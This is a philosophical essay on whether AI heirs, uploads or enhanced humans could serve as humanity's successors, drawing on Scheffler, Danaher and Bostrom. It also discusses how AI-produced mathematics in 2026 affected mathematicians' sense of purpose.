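Crocker mentions AI only briefly. He thinks our attitude to artificial successors would depend almost entirely on whether we believed that artificial consciousness was possible. But his own kidnapping example shows that other things matter too. The captives' descendants are conscious, yet he thinks that three of Scheffler's four reasons wouldn't apply to them. Those three reasons also wouldn't apply to conscious AI heirs who had never heard of Hamlet, and neither would our love for our own species.

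He also concedes that science fiction cases may not be fair objections, since Scheffler was writing about the real world and its probable futures. That defence is reasonable for the case of resurrected mummies but weaker for AI heirs, because some philosophers already propose artificial successors as a fallback for humanity.

Our reasons to care about successors may weaken as they become less like us, whether or not they are human. Westerink (2020) argues in *Motivating future-oriented actions* that how long humanity must last for us to lead lives we value depends on how much we share with later generations. Westerink also discusses Avner De-Shalit's view that people care about the survival of their own community, not of humanity as a whole. If either is right, a Welsh villager might care more about AI heirs who spoke Welsh and sang in chapel than about humans a hundred thousand years from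 now.

### Valuing

Scheffler writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value", because many things that we value apart from humanity itself would disappear if humanity did. His examples include beautiful singing, intimate friendship, warm family celebrations, hilarious jokes and gestures of kindness. Valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so people who value these things have a reason to want successors who will keep them going.

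It matters who the successors are, even if they look after what we value. The items on Scheffler's list consist largely of people doing and feeling things, so we can't replace the people and leave everything else the same. AI heirs might sing beautifully, but they would have fewer chances to be kind to one another if they rarely needed anything, and they would need something like a family to have a warm family celebration.

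The heirs might also have valuable things of their own, such as friendships as good as ours but very different, in which thousands of systems share every thought. Meijers and Wolters explain that Scheffler doesn't think something's value is enough to give us a reason to create more of it, because we also have to value it ourselves. The last generation would therefore have no reason of valuation to want these friendships to exist, however good they were. People would gain such a reason if they got to know the heirs and came to admire how they lived.

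Wallace suggests that we may care about people's engagement with value in general, and not only about the particular things we value ourselves. This could give us a reason to care about AI heirs sooner. His suggestion is close to Shiffrin's view, but Wallace sees this concern as part of our attachment to humanity, so it is unclear how much of it would carry over to AI heirs.

Greaves finds Scheffler's four categories untidy. She thinks that love of humanity is a special case of valuation, and that reciprocity is an addition to interest. This makes sense for human successors because they could satisfy all four reasons at once. But with AI heirs it helps to separate love from valuation, because someone might be delighted that singing would continue and still be heartbroken about the end of humanity.

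Meijers and Wolters suggest that love of humanity may be the fundamental reason, because people invest themselves in projects that outlast them only if they already care about what happens later. If love of humanity did underlie the other reasons, AI heirs would have little to offer. But people can care about what happens later without loving humanity. The cosmologist, for example, may just want somebody to know the answer to her question.

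### Reciprocity

Future generations depend on us for their existence and for the state of the world they inherit. Scheffler thinks that we also depend on them. He thinks our activities are valuable, and we can be confident of their value, only if people live on after us. He also thinks we would be deeply distressed if those people were about to disappear. He concludes that we have reasons of reciprocity to care about them, much as two people do if they regularly help each other.

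We can depend on future people in this way even though they can't send anything back to us. A novel becomes the first volume of a trilogy only if its author writes two more, and the later volumes don't have to change a word of it. Similarly, later researchers could make today's work the beginning of something without affecting the past.

Humans and AI heirs would seem to depend on each other. AI heirs would depend on us even more than our children do, because engineers would decide what they could do and perhaps what they wanted. In an infertile world, we would depend on them for whatever value they could restore to our activities.

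Scheffler doesn't require future humans to do anything for our sake. Our great-grandchildren will give our activities a future mostly by living their own lives, and AI heirs could do the same. This is a reply to the objection that the heirs' appreciation would mean little if engineers built them to appreciate us.

A bigger difficulty is that people who expect human successors don't need AI heirs for their lives to have value, while the heirs would need people for almost everything. Reciprocity would therefore give us little reason to care about AI heirs now and much more reason if humanity were dying out, even though the heirs' needs might be the same in both situations.

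Reciprocity would also affect how the last generation should build AI heirs. People who relied on the heirs to give their work a future, and then left them with a failing power station and no spare parts, would be taking much more than they gave. Meijers and Wolters find it unclear how mutual dependence gives us non-moral reasons, since people who respond to reciprocity in ordinary life may be responding partly to moral reasons. The power station example supports their suspicion, because the plain objection to leaving the heirs in that state is that it would be unfair, which is a moral objection.

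In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that the living have moral duties to the dead. If someone makes a great sacrifice that goes beyond her duty, reasonably judging that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, they think that failing to promote that good wrongs her. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has questioned whether this gives us a duty to prevent human extinction.

If the account is right, AI heirs could owe us something too. The last humans might go without heating for years to keep the heirs' computers running, in the hope that the heirs would complete the study of the universe. Heirs who then abandoned astronomy out of boredom might wrong those humans. They could do so only if they were persons who could be at fault, and even then they could fairly object that nobody had asked them whether they wanted the task.

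### Whether beneficence could explain all this

Greaves concludes that Scheffler exaggerates how far his view is from the broadly utilitarian account. On the reading she favours, future generations matter, and because we are fairly decent and recognise this, we love humanity and take satisfaction in helping the people to come. She adds that utilitarians can say how much better the world will be if future people flourish, without talking about duty, and that most of them have never thought sympathy was the only moral motive.

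The two accounts are hard to tell apart when the successors are human, because the people whose happiness is at stake belong to the humanity we love. The difference is clearer with AI heirs. Suppose the last generation can choose to be succeeded by AI heirs who know our music or by an equal number of equally happy strangers who don't. The successors' welfare gives a utilitarian no reason to prefer either group. Most people would surely choose the heirs because of their own attachments.

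Greaves could reply that the choice also affects living people, who would be happier with the heirs. But a woman choosing on her deathbed, with only minutes left to enjoy the result, would still care which successors she chose. Attachment seems to explain this better than her own happiness does.

Still, attachments can be outweighed. Meijers and Wolters compare Scheffler's project to an elaborate account of the non-moral reasons that people in rich countries have to prevent global poverty. Such reasons might exist, but they would be relatively trivial compared with how bad poverty is. Likewise, no composer's need for an audience could justify creating heirs who would suffer for centuries. Attachments deserve more weight when we choose between successors who would all do well.

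Meijers and Wolters also suggest that Scheffler's reasons could support duties to people alive now. If justice requires us to protect each other's ability to lead lives we value, and that ability depends on having successors, we may owe it to each other to make sure there are some. In an infertile world, engineers who could build AI heirs might owe it to the composer to try. But they might also owe it to her neighbour, who finds the idea horrifying, not to build them.

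### The account in *One Life to Lead*

Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025) treats attachments as central to leading a human life, even though they expose us to grief and loss. His view of valuing stays much the same, but he puts less stress on causal links when describing what we want to survive. Esoteric Revue's *One Life to Lead* (2025), a post on a reader's blog, quotes him as saying that we want humanity to survive as a "biologically grounded" form of life that has a history, lasts through time and is rich in interpretation.

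This is close to Wallace's enriched humanity and a little more encouraging for AI heirs than the familiar chain. Newcomers can sometimes join a form of life by growing up in it. AI heirs who grew up among humans could share our history, and perhaps our ways of interpreting the world, but they wouldn't be biologically grounded. How much this matters depends on what "grounded" means. Neapolitan cooking, for example, is grounded in the produce of Campania, but people can still cook it in Toronto, though perhaps less well.

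The book also helps explain why preferring human successors needn't insult AI persons. Scheffler says we have special reasons to help the people close to us even though they aren't more valuable than anyone else. Similarly, someone could prefer a human future without thinking humans are better than AI persons, just as the widower could put his AI companion ahead of human strangers without thinking less of them.

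Nagel, in the London Review of Books, reports that Scheffler regards such attachments as part of morality, within limits set by fairness and equal treatment. Nagel wishes Scheffler had said more about those limits. They would matter a great deal if AI persons existed, because wanting our successors to be human would hardly entitle us to switch AI persons off.

Much of the book argues against temporal neutrality, the view that it makes no difference in itself when good and bad things happen. *All in good time* (2026), a commentary on its second chapter, suggests that we have more fundamental reasons to reject neutrality than those our relationships give us. Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* allows departures from neutrality in personal decisions but defends it for judgements about society's welfare. AI heirs might last long enough for this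 to matter. The composer can reasonably care most about the heirs who will still know her quartets, but a government deciding how durable to make their power supply would be less justified in considering only the first two hundred years.

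## Whether superior successors would make present work superfluous

The cosmologist in the last generation wants somebody to answer her question after she dies. Suppose she learns that AI heirs will certainly answer it about a week after they first consider it. Her field now has a future, but it is hard to see how her work could make a difference to it. She may be no more motivated to return to her research than she was when she expected no successors.

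Scheffler describes today's best cancer research as perhaps only one step in a long process. That is comforting if later researchers will build on this work, but less so if they will make progress without it.

More capable successors could make her work superfluous in three ways. They might reach her result without her, as Alfred Russel Wallace reached the theory of natural selection while Darwin was still writing his book on it. They might use her result but soon replace it with a better one, as surveyors replaced the first charts of the Australian coast. Or they might find it trivial, as an adult does when a seven-year-old discovers that two odd numbers always add up to an even number.

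Work can suffer one of these losses without the others. AI heirs could easily read a nurse's diary from Warsaw in 1944, but no amount of intelligence would have let them write it. Similarly, nobody else would have happened to write a composer's quartets, so nobody can beat her to them, as someone could beat a mathematician to a theorem. She has more to fear from heirs who write much better quartets.

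### A proof that takes five years

Suppose a mathematician needs five years to prove a theorem. What other people gain from her proof depends on what machines would do.

| What the machines would do | What other people gain from her proof |
|---|---|
| Find it in year four | Nothing, because they already have the theorem |
| Find it in year six | The theorem a year sooner |
| Find it in year fifty | The theorem 45 years sooner |
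| Prove a more general theorem in year seven, but only by building on her proof | Both theorems, which they would otherwise never have had |

If a mathematician would need five years to prove a theorem and machines prove it in the fourth, she adds no new theorem. But she knows the problem better than almost anyone, so she may be able to explain the machines' proof or notice that it also settles a related question. She has also had four years of absorbing work, though she loses the fifth, which might have been the best.

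If they would finish in year six, she gives everyone the result a year early. That year can matter a great deal, as with a vaccine that saves lives, or hardly at all, as with a theorem about prime numbers that may have no use for a century. Her work looks less worthwhile once the cost of her time is counted. OpenAI estimates in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that finding solutions to ten sets of research problems took about $2,000 worth of computing at its own prices, which is less than most American mathematicians earn in a month. Still, for one year she and her readers would understand something that no machine had worked out.

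If a mathematician took five years to prove a theorem that machines would need fifty years to prove, other mathematicians could build whole careers on it in the 45 years between. But heirs who lasted a million years would have the theorem for nearly all of that time either way, so her work would make hardly any difference to the distant future. By that standard, Darwin made little difference to the distant future of biology, and very few scientists have made more. If this made research pointless, that would have been true long before there were computers.

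She can't know in advance how fast the machines will be. If she gives them a 90% chance of finishing in year four and a 10% chance of taking until year fifty, her proof gives the world an expected head start of 4.5 years. So she could believe that her work was very probably superfluous and still have a decent reason to begin. If the 10% shrank to 1%, the expected head start would be about five months.

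She makes a more lasting difference if the machines can get further only by building on her proof. Machines already build on human work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes a proof by OpenAI's model Astra whose key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers that rely on it, in AI solutions to two very different problems. We can't tell from either case whether the machine would have succeeded without the earlier work, and few mathematicians will ever learn whether their own work was needed.

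AI systems also learn from human mathematics in bulk. Every published proof therefore contributes to them in a sense, although they would probably be just as good without any particular one. This kind of contribution may also end if machines start learning mainly from each other's proofs.

### What happened to mathematics in 2026

In October 2026, many mathematicians experienced AI solving problems before they could. OpenAI had published a disputed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, in September. On 6 October it posted 722 more manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average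 result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a human who had done this would instantly get a Fields Medal, mathematics' most famous prize. None of the 722 manuscripts solves a Millennium problem outright.

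Nobody yet knows how much of this is correct. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than a day. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that these had no Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

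Even when a proof is written in Lean, people may not understand it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the paper that came with it. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. The proof that the computer checked may therefore not be the one mathematicians were struggling to read.

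The model also failed on thousands of problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish these as well, because that is how open science works. The list would also help anyone choosing a topic, since those are the problems a machine is least likely to solve first.

The claims have since grown. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician reports that on 20 November someone at Anthropic, a rival company, claimed to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis with the help of its model Claude. The proof is roughly 250,000 pages long and would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

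### What mathematicians say they have lost

Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports several mathematicians' reactions to the October release. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, and his group was making about one breakthrough a year. He compared their work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, and the release to a trillion-dollar company blowing up the site, handing him the bones and driving off. Terence Tao remarked that nobody can unhear a spoiler. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said that she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on a problem she loved, and not for the answer.

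Zaremsky has the bones and Chu has her answer, but they miss the activity because the machines arrived while they were still at work. If AI heirs had solved the problem after Chu's death, they would have spoiled nothing for her. The last generation might even live alongside abler machines if the machines withheld their answers for a few decades, as newspapers hold back crossword solutions. Some people would still find it hard to work on a problem knowing that the machines already had the answer.

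Others mind no longer being needed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects to prove any theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He may still prove theorems for pleasure, but this would not make him needed again. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson argues that we should keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, partly because people who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways. He concedes that this won't persuade anyone who is happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

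Some mathematicians think the point of mathematics is understanding. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes William Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, the October release left a lot of work undone. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The Decoder's *ai keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes Tao's worry that proofs will arrive faster than people can review them. He thinks mathematicians will still have to decide which results matter and how to present them.

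That role will last only as long as machines are worse than people at judging and explaining. But even if machines explained every proof perfectly, nobody could understand one for you. People who never proved anything new could still come to understand far more mathematics than anybody does today. That would be a good reason for the last generation to keep studying, but it wouldn't give them anything to pass on, because the heirs would have their own understanding.

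These reactions are weak evidence about how people in general would feel. Proofs and Prompts collected its testimonies within days, from people who chose to write in, and many of them were worried about their jobs. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal that was due the following week. Other mathematicians were delighted, and Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard as welcoming "a new era". Still, the reactions suggest that people can lose heart about their work when they are sure the field will go on without them. Scheffler's two scenarios don't test for this, because in both of them the field has no future.

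### Whether science is meant to go out of date

Scientists had to accept being surpassed long before computers existed. In his 1917 Munich lecture "Science as a Vocation", the sociologist Max Weber told students that every scientist knows her results will be out of date in ten, twenty or fifty years. He thought this was part of the meaning of scientific work. Each answer raises new questions, and scientists can't work without hoping that others will get further. He contrasted science with art, where a work that really succeeds never goes out of date.

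Weber had misgivings about this. He took from Tolstoy the idea that Abraham could die satisfied because there was nothing more in life for him to see, whereas modern people die knowing they have seen only a fraction of what progress will bring. So the worry that successors will far surpass us is at least a century old, and it arose when people expected those successors to be human.

Inc. Russia reports a recent case that fits Weber's description well. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi helped develop the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers have used it. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that its model had refuted it, and the two men are now helping to check the proof. If the refutation is sound, the model will have surpassed their work in much the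 way Weber had in mind, because its result depended on someone having proposed the hypothesis.

If AI surpasses scientists' work quickly enough, it can change what they contribute, rather than only speeding up what has always happened. When a scientist's paper stays current for ten years, other people can teach, apply and criticise it, and their work then starts from hers even if they end up rejecting it. If machines surpass the paper on the afternoon she posts it, nobody has time to do any of this, and the machines may never have looked at it, so her successors no longer build on her work.

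Apart from speed, AI could also differ from human successors in whether students could hope to outdo it. Weber was speaking to students who might one day outdo him. If machines became better than people at every part of research, no student would ever again outdo the leading researchers, however hard she worked.

Aaronson mocks a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work. He imagines G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all his strange identities. But Hardy and Ramanujan later wrote papers together, and each could do things the other couldn't. Someone whose new colleague was better at everything, and a thousand times faster, would have much less to look forward to.

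### Danaher's limit on superiority

In a footnote, Danaher keeps his artificial offspring close to human ability so that they stay interested in our projects. He doesn't mention present work becoming superfluous there, but the limit might seem to prevent that too, because heirs who found the cosmologist's problem difficult would be glad to have her notes.

The limit helps less than one might expect, because Danaher also wants the offspring to be tireless. If the mathematician works 2,000 hours a year, her proof takes 10,000 hours. A machine with the same ability, working day and night, would finish it in under fourteen months. Danaher's offspring could therefore beat her easily without being any cleverer, and there might be thousands of them. Scientific American's report on the Astra proof attributes the model's success to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together, not to any profound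 leap.

Great ability also might not make AI heirs lose interest in us. Mathematicians who can easily prove Euclid's theorems still enjoy reading him, and parents keep their children's drawings even though they could draw better ones. What the heirs care about might depend more on how people raise them than on how clever they are.

Danaher's argument gives reasons both for and against limiting how far the offspring surpass us, because he also hopes they will complete projects that are beyond us. Someone who just wants those projects finished has no reason to want heirs only slightly better than we are, just as a cancer patient has no reason to want a doctor only slightly better than the last one. But someone who wants to help finish them needs heirs who can use her help. Since Danaher's whole case rests on the meaning of our present lives, he may need the limit more than his footnote suggests.

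He would also have trouble enforcing it. Heirs who were persons might want to improve their own abilities, as people do, and the humans who had asked them not to would be dead.

### Whether to start a journey that others will overtake

Travellers to other stars would face a similar problem, which Andrew Kennedy analysed in a 2006 paper on what he called the wait calculation. A faster ship launched much later may overtake one that leaves today, but a crew that keeps waiting for better engines never leaves.

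Suppose the journey would take 1,000 years with today's engines, and that engines get 2% faster every year. A crew that waits *t* years arrives *t* + 1,000/1.02<sup>*t*</sup> years from now. They arrive soonest if they wait about 150 years. The journey then takes about 50 years, and they arrive some 800 years before a crew that left today. The crew should leave once another year of waiting would shorten the journey by less than a year.

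A mathematician who only wanted an answer could reason the same way. If she expected new tools in three years that would cut her five-year project to one year, she would finish a year sooner by waiting for them.

But mathematicians often enjoy the work itself, and they help to improve the tools. If they had all stopped in 2015 to wait for better ones, Astra would not have had the 2016 and 2019 papers that it combined. An individual also can't wait as long as a civilisation can, so a woman of sixty who wants to prove a theorem herself has good reason to start now.

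Sometimes the news that someone else has solved a problem is enough to keep people from working on it, whether or not the solution ever appears. Bessis once announced a theorem at the bottom of the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He now thinks his claim removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. OpenAI may have had a similar effect on a larger scale. Hindustan Times reports that the company said in October that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the prize problems, but is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Anyone with a promising idea about Yang–Mills now has to choose between giving it up and spending years on a proof that OpenAI may already have.

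### When nobody needs the work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the extreme case, a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. Under what he calls shallow redundancy, people no longer need jobs, but they still have practical reasons to exercise, learn languages and bring up their children. Under deep redundancy, even these activities lose their practical point, because a pill would keep people as fit as running does and a machine might bring up their children better than they could.

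Bostrom thinks that people could still live well in such a world. They could enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake and set artificial goals, as players do in a game. This seems right, though incomplete. Hundreds of people still climb Everest every year, even though a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. Scheffler doubts that games would satisfy people if too little else mattered, but plenty would still matter if our heirs flourished, although it wouldn't depend on us.

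That will not satisfy the cosmologist, who went into astronomy to find something out rather than to keep busy. But Bostrom also points to purposes that come from people's relationships and traditions and require their own efforts. For example, a man who has promised to visit his brother's grave can't keep that promise by sending a machine, however capable it is.

The last generation would have some purposes of this kind towards the heirs. However able the heirs were, they could learn what the composer's mother used to sing to her, or what it was like to wait for exam results in Lagos in 1995, only from someone who remembered it. Given enough time, they could rediscover every theorem humans ever proved, but not a diary that the nurse never wrote. If the cosmologist wants to leave them something they would never otherwise have, she might do better to write her memoirs.

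## Uploads and novel AI compared as humanity's survivors

The cosmologist might hope to become one of the heirs instead of leaving them her memoirs. If engineers could copy the structure and workings of her brain closely enough, the upload would remember her childhood, care about her question and go on working for as long as somebody kept it powered. Because this artificial mind would come from a human one, people who think of AI heirs as strangers might accept it.

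### Five candidates

Uploads are somewhere in the middle of a range of possible heirs, ordered by how close they are to us. Enhanced humans, who have human parents but, say, better memories or slower ageing, are the closest. Uploads come next, followed by the later minds they might make, perhaps by altering copies of themselves or combining two people's memories. AI systems that developers train to imitate particular people are further away, and novel AI, which copies nobody in particular, is the furthest.

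| Candidate | Biological descent | Psychological continuity with people now alive | Shared values | Memory of us | Place in human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced humans | Yes | Only if they are people now alive | Probably, if we bring them up | From parents and teachers | Yes, by birth |
| Uploads | No, but they copy a brain that has it | Yes, if the copying works | Yes, at first | First-hand | Yes, if friends and family accept them |
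| Minds that uploads make | No | Partial, and fading | Uncertain | Partly inherited | Through the uploads |
| Imitations of people | No | No | In what they say, at least | From records | Only if relatives play along |
| Novel AI | No | No | Depends on training and upbringing | From records, or first-hand if it knew us | Only those it forms itself |

The table orders the candidates by how closely their origins link them to us, but the other columns would often give a different order. An enhanced great-granddaughter would have human ancestors but would never have met the widower, whose AI companion has argued with him about football for thirty years. An upload of a man who hated music would remember the composer but be no use to her as a listener. An upload's place in a family also depends partly on how the family treats it. A dead woman's upload arguably still has a sister if it phones her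 every Sunday and she answers.

Uploads and imitations are easy to confuse because both could talk to us in a dead person's voice. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy her style and opinions convincingly, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. A true emulation of her brain would have the memory or tell you that it didn't.

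A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. A lifetime of letters and video would contain more, and an imitation based on them might be good enough for some purposes. The widower might enjoy hearing a machine tell his wife's jokes. But if he asked whether she had really liked Madeira, and she had never told anyone, the machine's answer would be made up.

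### Surviving and having survivors

People who talk about uploading often confuse two questions: whether I will still exist, and whether anyone else will live on after me. Scheffler calls my own survival a personal afterlife and the survival of others a collective afterlife. If the composer's upload really is the composer, then uploading, like recovering from pneumonia, prolongs her own life without giving her a collective afterlife. Her survival does give one to her neighbour, who refuses to be uploaded and will die before her.

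Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person or only a copy. A composer who is uploaded has every reason to care which it is, but the question matters less to the collective afterlife. If the upload is only a copy, the composer dies, but somebody else lives on after her with her memories and her half-finished quartet. Provided the upload is a person at all, somebody will be there to finish the quartet in either case.

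Scheffler allows that confidence in either a collective or a religious afterlife might be enough to let people lead lives full of things that matter to them, though he thinks believers would still lose interest in projects like cancer research if humanity were about to end. Uploading would do more for worldly projects than heaven would, because the uploads would still be here to use the telescopes. But it couldn't reunite the widower with his wife, as heaven might, because she died before anyone could copy her. Scheffler thinks seeing the dead again is one of the strongest reasons for wanting a personal afterlife.

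He also sees a danger that belief in a personal afterlife may reconcile people too easily to the end of life on earth. Someone who expects to be uploaded might worry less about everyone who can't be.

Scheffler offers a choice to show how much humanity's survival matters to us. You can die sooner, with humanity lasting long after you, or live longer as the only human on earth. He says he would choose to die sooner, and would even rather die along with everybody else than live on alone. These preferences may reflect an aversion to solitude more than concern for future generations. Niko Kolodny therefore suggested a version in which, if you choose the longer life, the rest of humanity lasts exactly as long as you do, so you are never alone.

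Uploading allows another version of Scheffler's choice, in which either you die at ninety and new generations follow you, or you and everyone now alive become uploads who never age and nobody new ever exists. Many people would find this much harder than the original choice, because the second option keeps everyone they love.

### A population with no newcomers

In the infertility scenario, no new people arrive, and eventually nobody is left. Undying uploads would separate these two outcomes. If all eight billion people in the infertile world became uploads and never made any new minds, would they still be dismayed?

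If humanity survived as uploads, the cancer researcher would be out of work, but she might be delighted, because people would have stopped suffering and dying from cancer, as she wanted. The cosmologist would do even better, since she could wait for the answer to her question herself. The composer would keep her audience, but it would never gain new members. Unlike Stendhal, who could hope for readers who hadn't been born yet, she could only hope that people who disliked her quartets would come to like them, which they might over three thousand years.

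Traditions could continue without successors, though they would be a little strange. At the Passover meal, the youngest person would be four hundred years old and already know the answers to the traditional questions, but she would still ask them.

These people would lack newcomers. Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth usually triumphs because its opponents die and a generation grows up familiar with it. In a fixed population, the opponents would have to change their minds instead. Nobody would bring up a child, or watch somebody hear Schubert for the first time. The uploads could copy themselves, but each copy of a sixty-year-old critic would start with his opinions, so a thousand copies would enlarge the audience without adding a fresh perspective.

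I suspect uploading would restore most of the confidence that Scheffler predicts people would lose, but much of the sadness would remain. People would again have reasons to start long projects, but they would feel somewhat like villagers whose school has closed for good. If so, most of our projects depend on there being people in the future, but not on those people being new. The wish for one generation to follow another would be separate, and people could have it even if all their projects were safe.

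But the uploads wouldn't last forever. If accidents permanently destroyed one in ten thousand of them each year, half of the eight billion would be gone after about 6,900 years, and the last one would probably disappear after roughly 230,000. The infertility scenario would still happen eventually, but most of us could probably accept that, since we already accept that the universe will end.

### Whether valuing depends on death

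Scheffler might think that undying uploads have a worse problem than a shortage of children. In the third lecture of *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that human valuing depends on the fact that we die. As Danaher lays out the argument in a post for IEET, much of what is central to our idea of a human life, including what we value in it, assumes that life will end and is always at risk. A life that could never end would lose much of this. It is unclear whether such a life would be human at all, so the idea of an immortal human life may be incoherent.

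Scheffler gives three arguments for the first step. We divide life into stages and judge success by them, so learning to read is an achievement for a child but not usually for an adult. Ideas such as danger, illness, safety and loss get much of their meaning from our knowledge that we can die. Our decisions matter partly because time is short. A woman who spends her thirties at sea can't spend them at home with her children, but an immortal would always get another chance at most things.

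Together with the first two lectures, this has the odd implication that things can matter to us as they do only if each of us dies and other people go on living.

Danaher accepts most of Scheffler's argument but points out that it is about lives that cannot end, even if the person wants them to. Many religious believers seem to hope for a life like that. Most enthusiasts for life extension want either a body that doesn't age but could still be destroyed in an accident, or a life that only their own decision could end. Uploads would have lives of these kinds. An upload on a single computer could die in a fire, while one with backups on three continents would be much safer. Danaher expects some of the argument to apply to such lives, but finds it hard to say how much.

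He is also unconvinced that immortals couldn't have stages of life. An upload might spend a century as an apprentice gardener, and other gardeners could judge it as an apprentice.

Time can be scarce even without death. A friend in trouble needs help tonight, and somebody who misses her sister's wedding can't go to it later. People can also suffer serious losses without anyone dying, as when friends fall out for good or a manuscript burns. Danaher concludes that immortality is a sort of bet, in which we give up familiar values for unfamiliar ones that may or may not make up for them. That seems a better conclusion than incoherence, because undying people could still care about things, though perhaps different things, or less urgently.

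Even this weaker version affects uploads and durable AI differently. Uploads would begin with values they acquired as mortals. If the composer hurries to finish things because her grandmother died a week before her first concert, her upload would hurry too, at least for a while. Nobody knows whether it would still hurry after ten thousand years. A novel AI built to last, as Danaher recommends, would never have had such a reason to hurry. But it wouldn't matter much if the AI's life didn't count as human, because nobody thought it did.

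Engineers could give each AI heir a life of eighty years and let younger ones take over. That would bring back life stages, scarcity and generations. But the engineers would be creating persons with a fixed date of death who could have lived much longer, and the heirs might understandably resent it.

### Uploads that feel nothing

If the composer's upload wasn't conscious, she would be dead, even though the upload had her memories and told her friends that the procedure had gone well. It would be no better an heir to other people than a novel AI that felt nothing.

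Uploads still seem the safer choice. If consciousness requires living tissue, neither uploads nor novel AI would be conscious, and only the enhanced humans would be. If the right organisation is enough, a sufficiently faithful upload would be conscious, because it would share the organisation of a brain we know is conscious. We would not have that reason to think a novel AI was conscious. An upload's reports of its feelings would also be better evidence than a chatbot's, since they would come from a copy of whatever makes people talk about their feelings.

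Uploads would be a worse choice than novel AI only if consciousness depended on special hardware that the novel AI had and the uploads didn't. The widower might then have an upload of his friend that felt nothing and an AI companion that really was fond of him. He would very likely wrongly trust the upload over the companion, because the upload would remember their schooldays.

### Uploads that drift away

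An upload could be conscious and begin with all our values, yet end up further from us than a novel AI. Suppose a village cellist becomes an upload and edits his own mind to remove his stage fright, then his boredom, then his need for company. Three hundred years later, he cares only about a branch of geometry. Meanwhile, a novel AI that grew up in the village runs the choir and knows whose graves are in the churchyard.

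The cellist's upload has the stronger link to a human being, though by now the link is an odd one. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers being a young officer. The officer could remember being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, but the general has forgotten it. Similarly, the upload might remember last year, and last year's upload the year before, all the way back to a man who loved Bach, with none of that love left.

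Uploads might also drift quickly. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems thinks digital minds could run much faster than biological brains. If the cellist's mind ran a thousand times faster, he would live through about eleven months while his sister slept for eight hours, and she could lose touch with him in a week.

The cellist's sister may love him anyway, as she would if he had joined a cult. The composer, who never met him, wants someone to play her quartets, and she has every reason to prefer the AI. So part of an upload's advantage over novel AI exists only for people who knew the original person. People who love humanity in general might still count the cellist as one of us, but only because of his past.

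### What brain emulation had achieved by 2026

Nobody is close to making a human upload. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for the nervous systems of small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping the 86 billion or so neurons in one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

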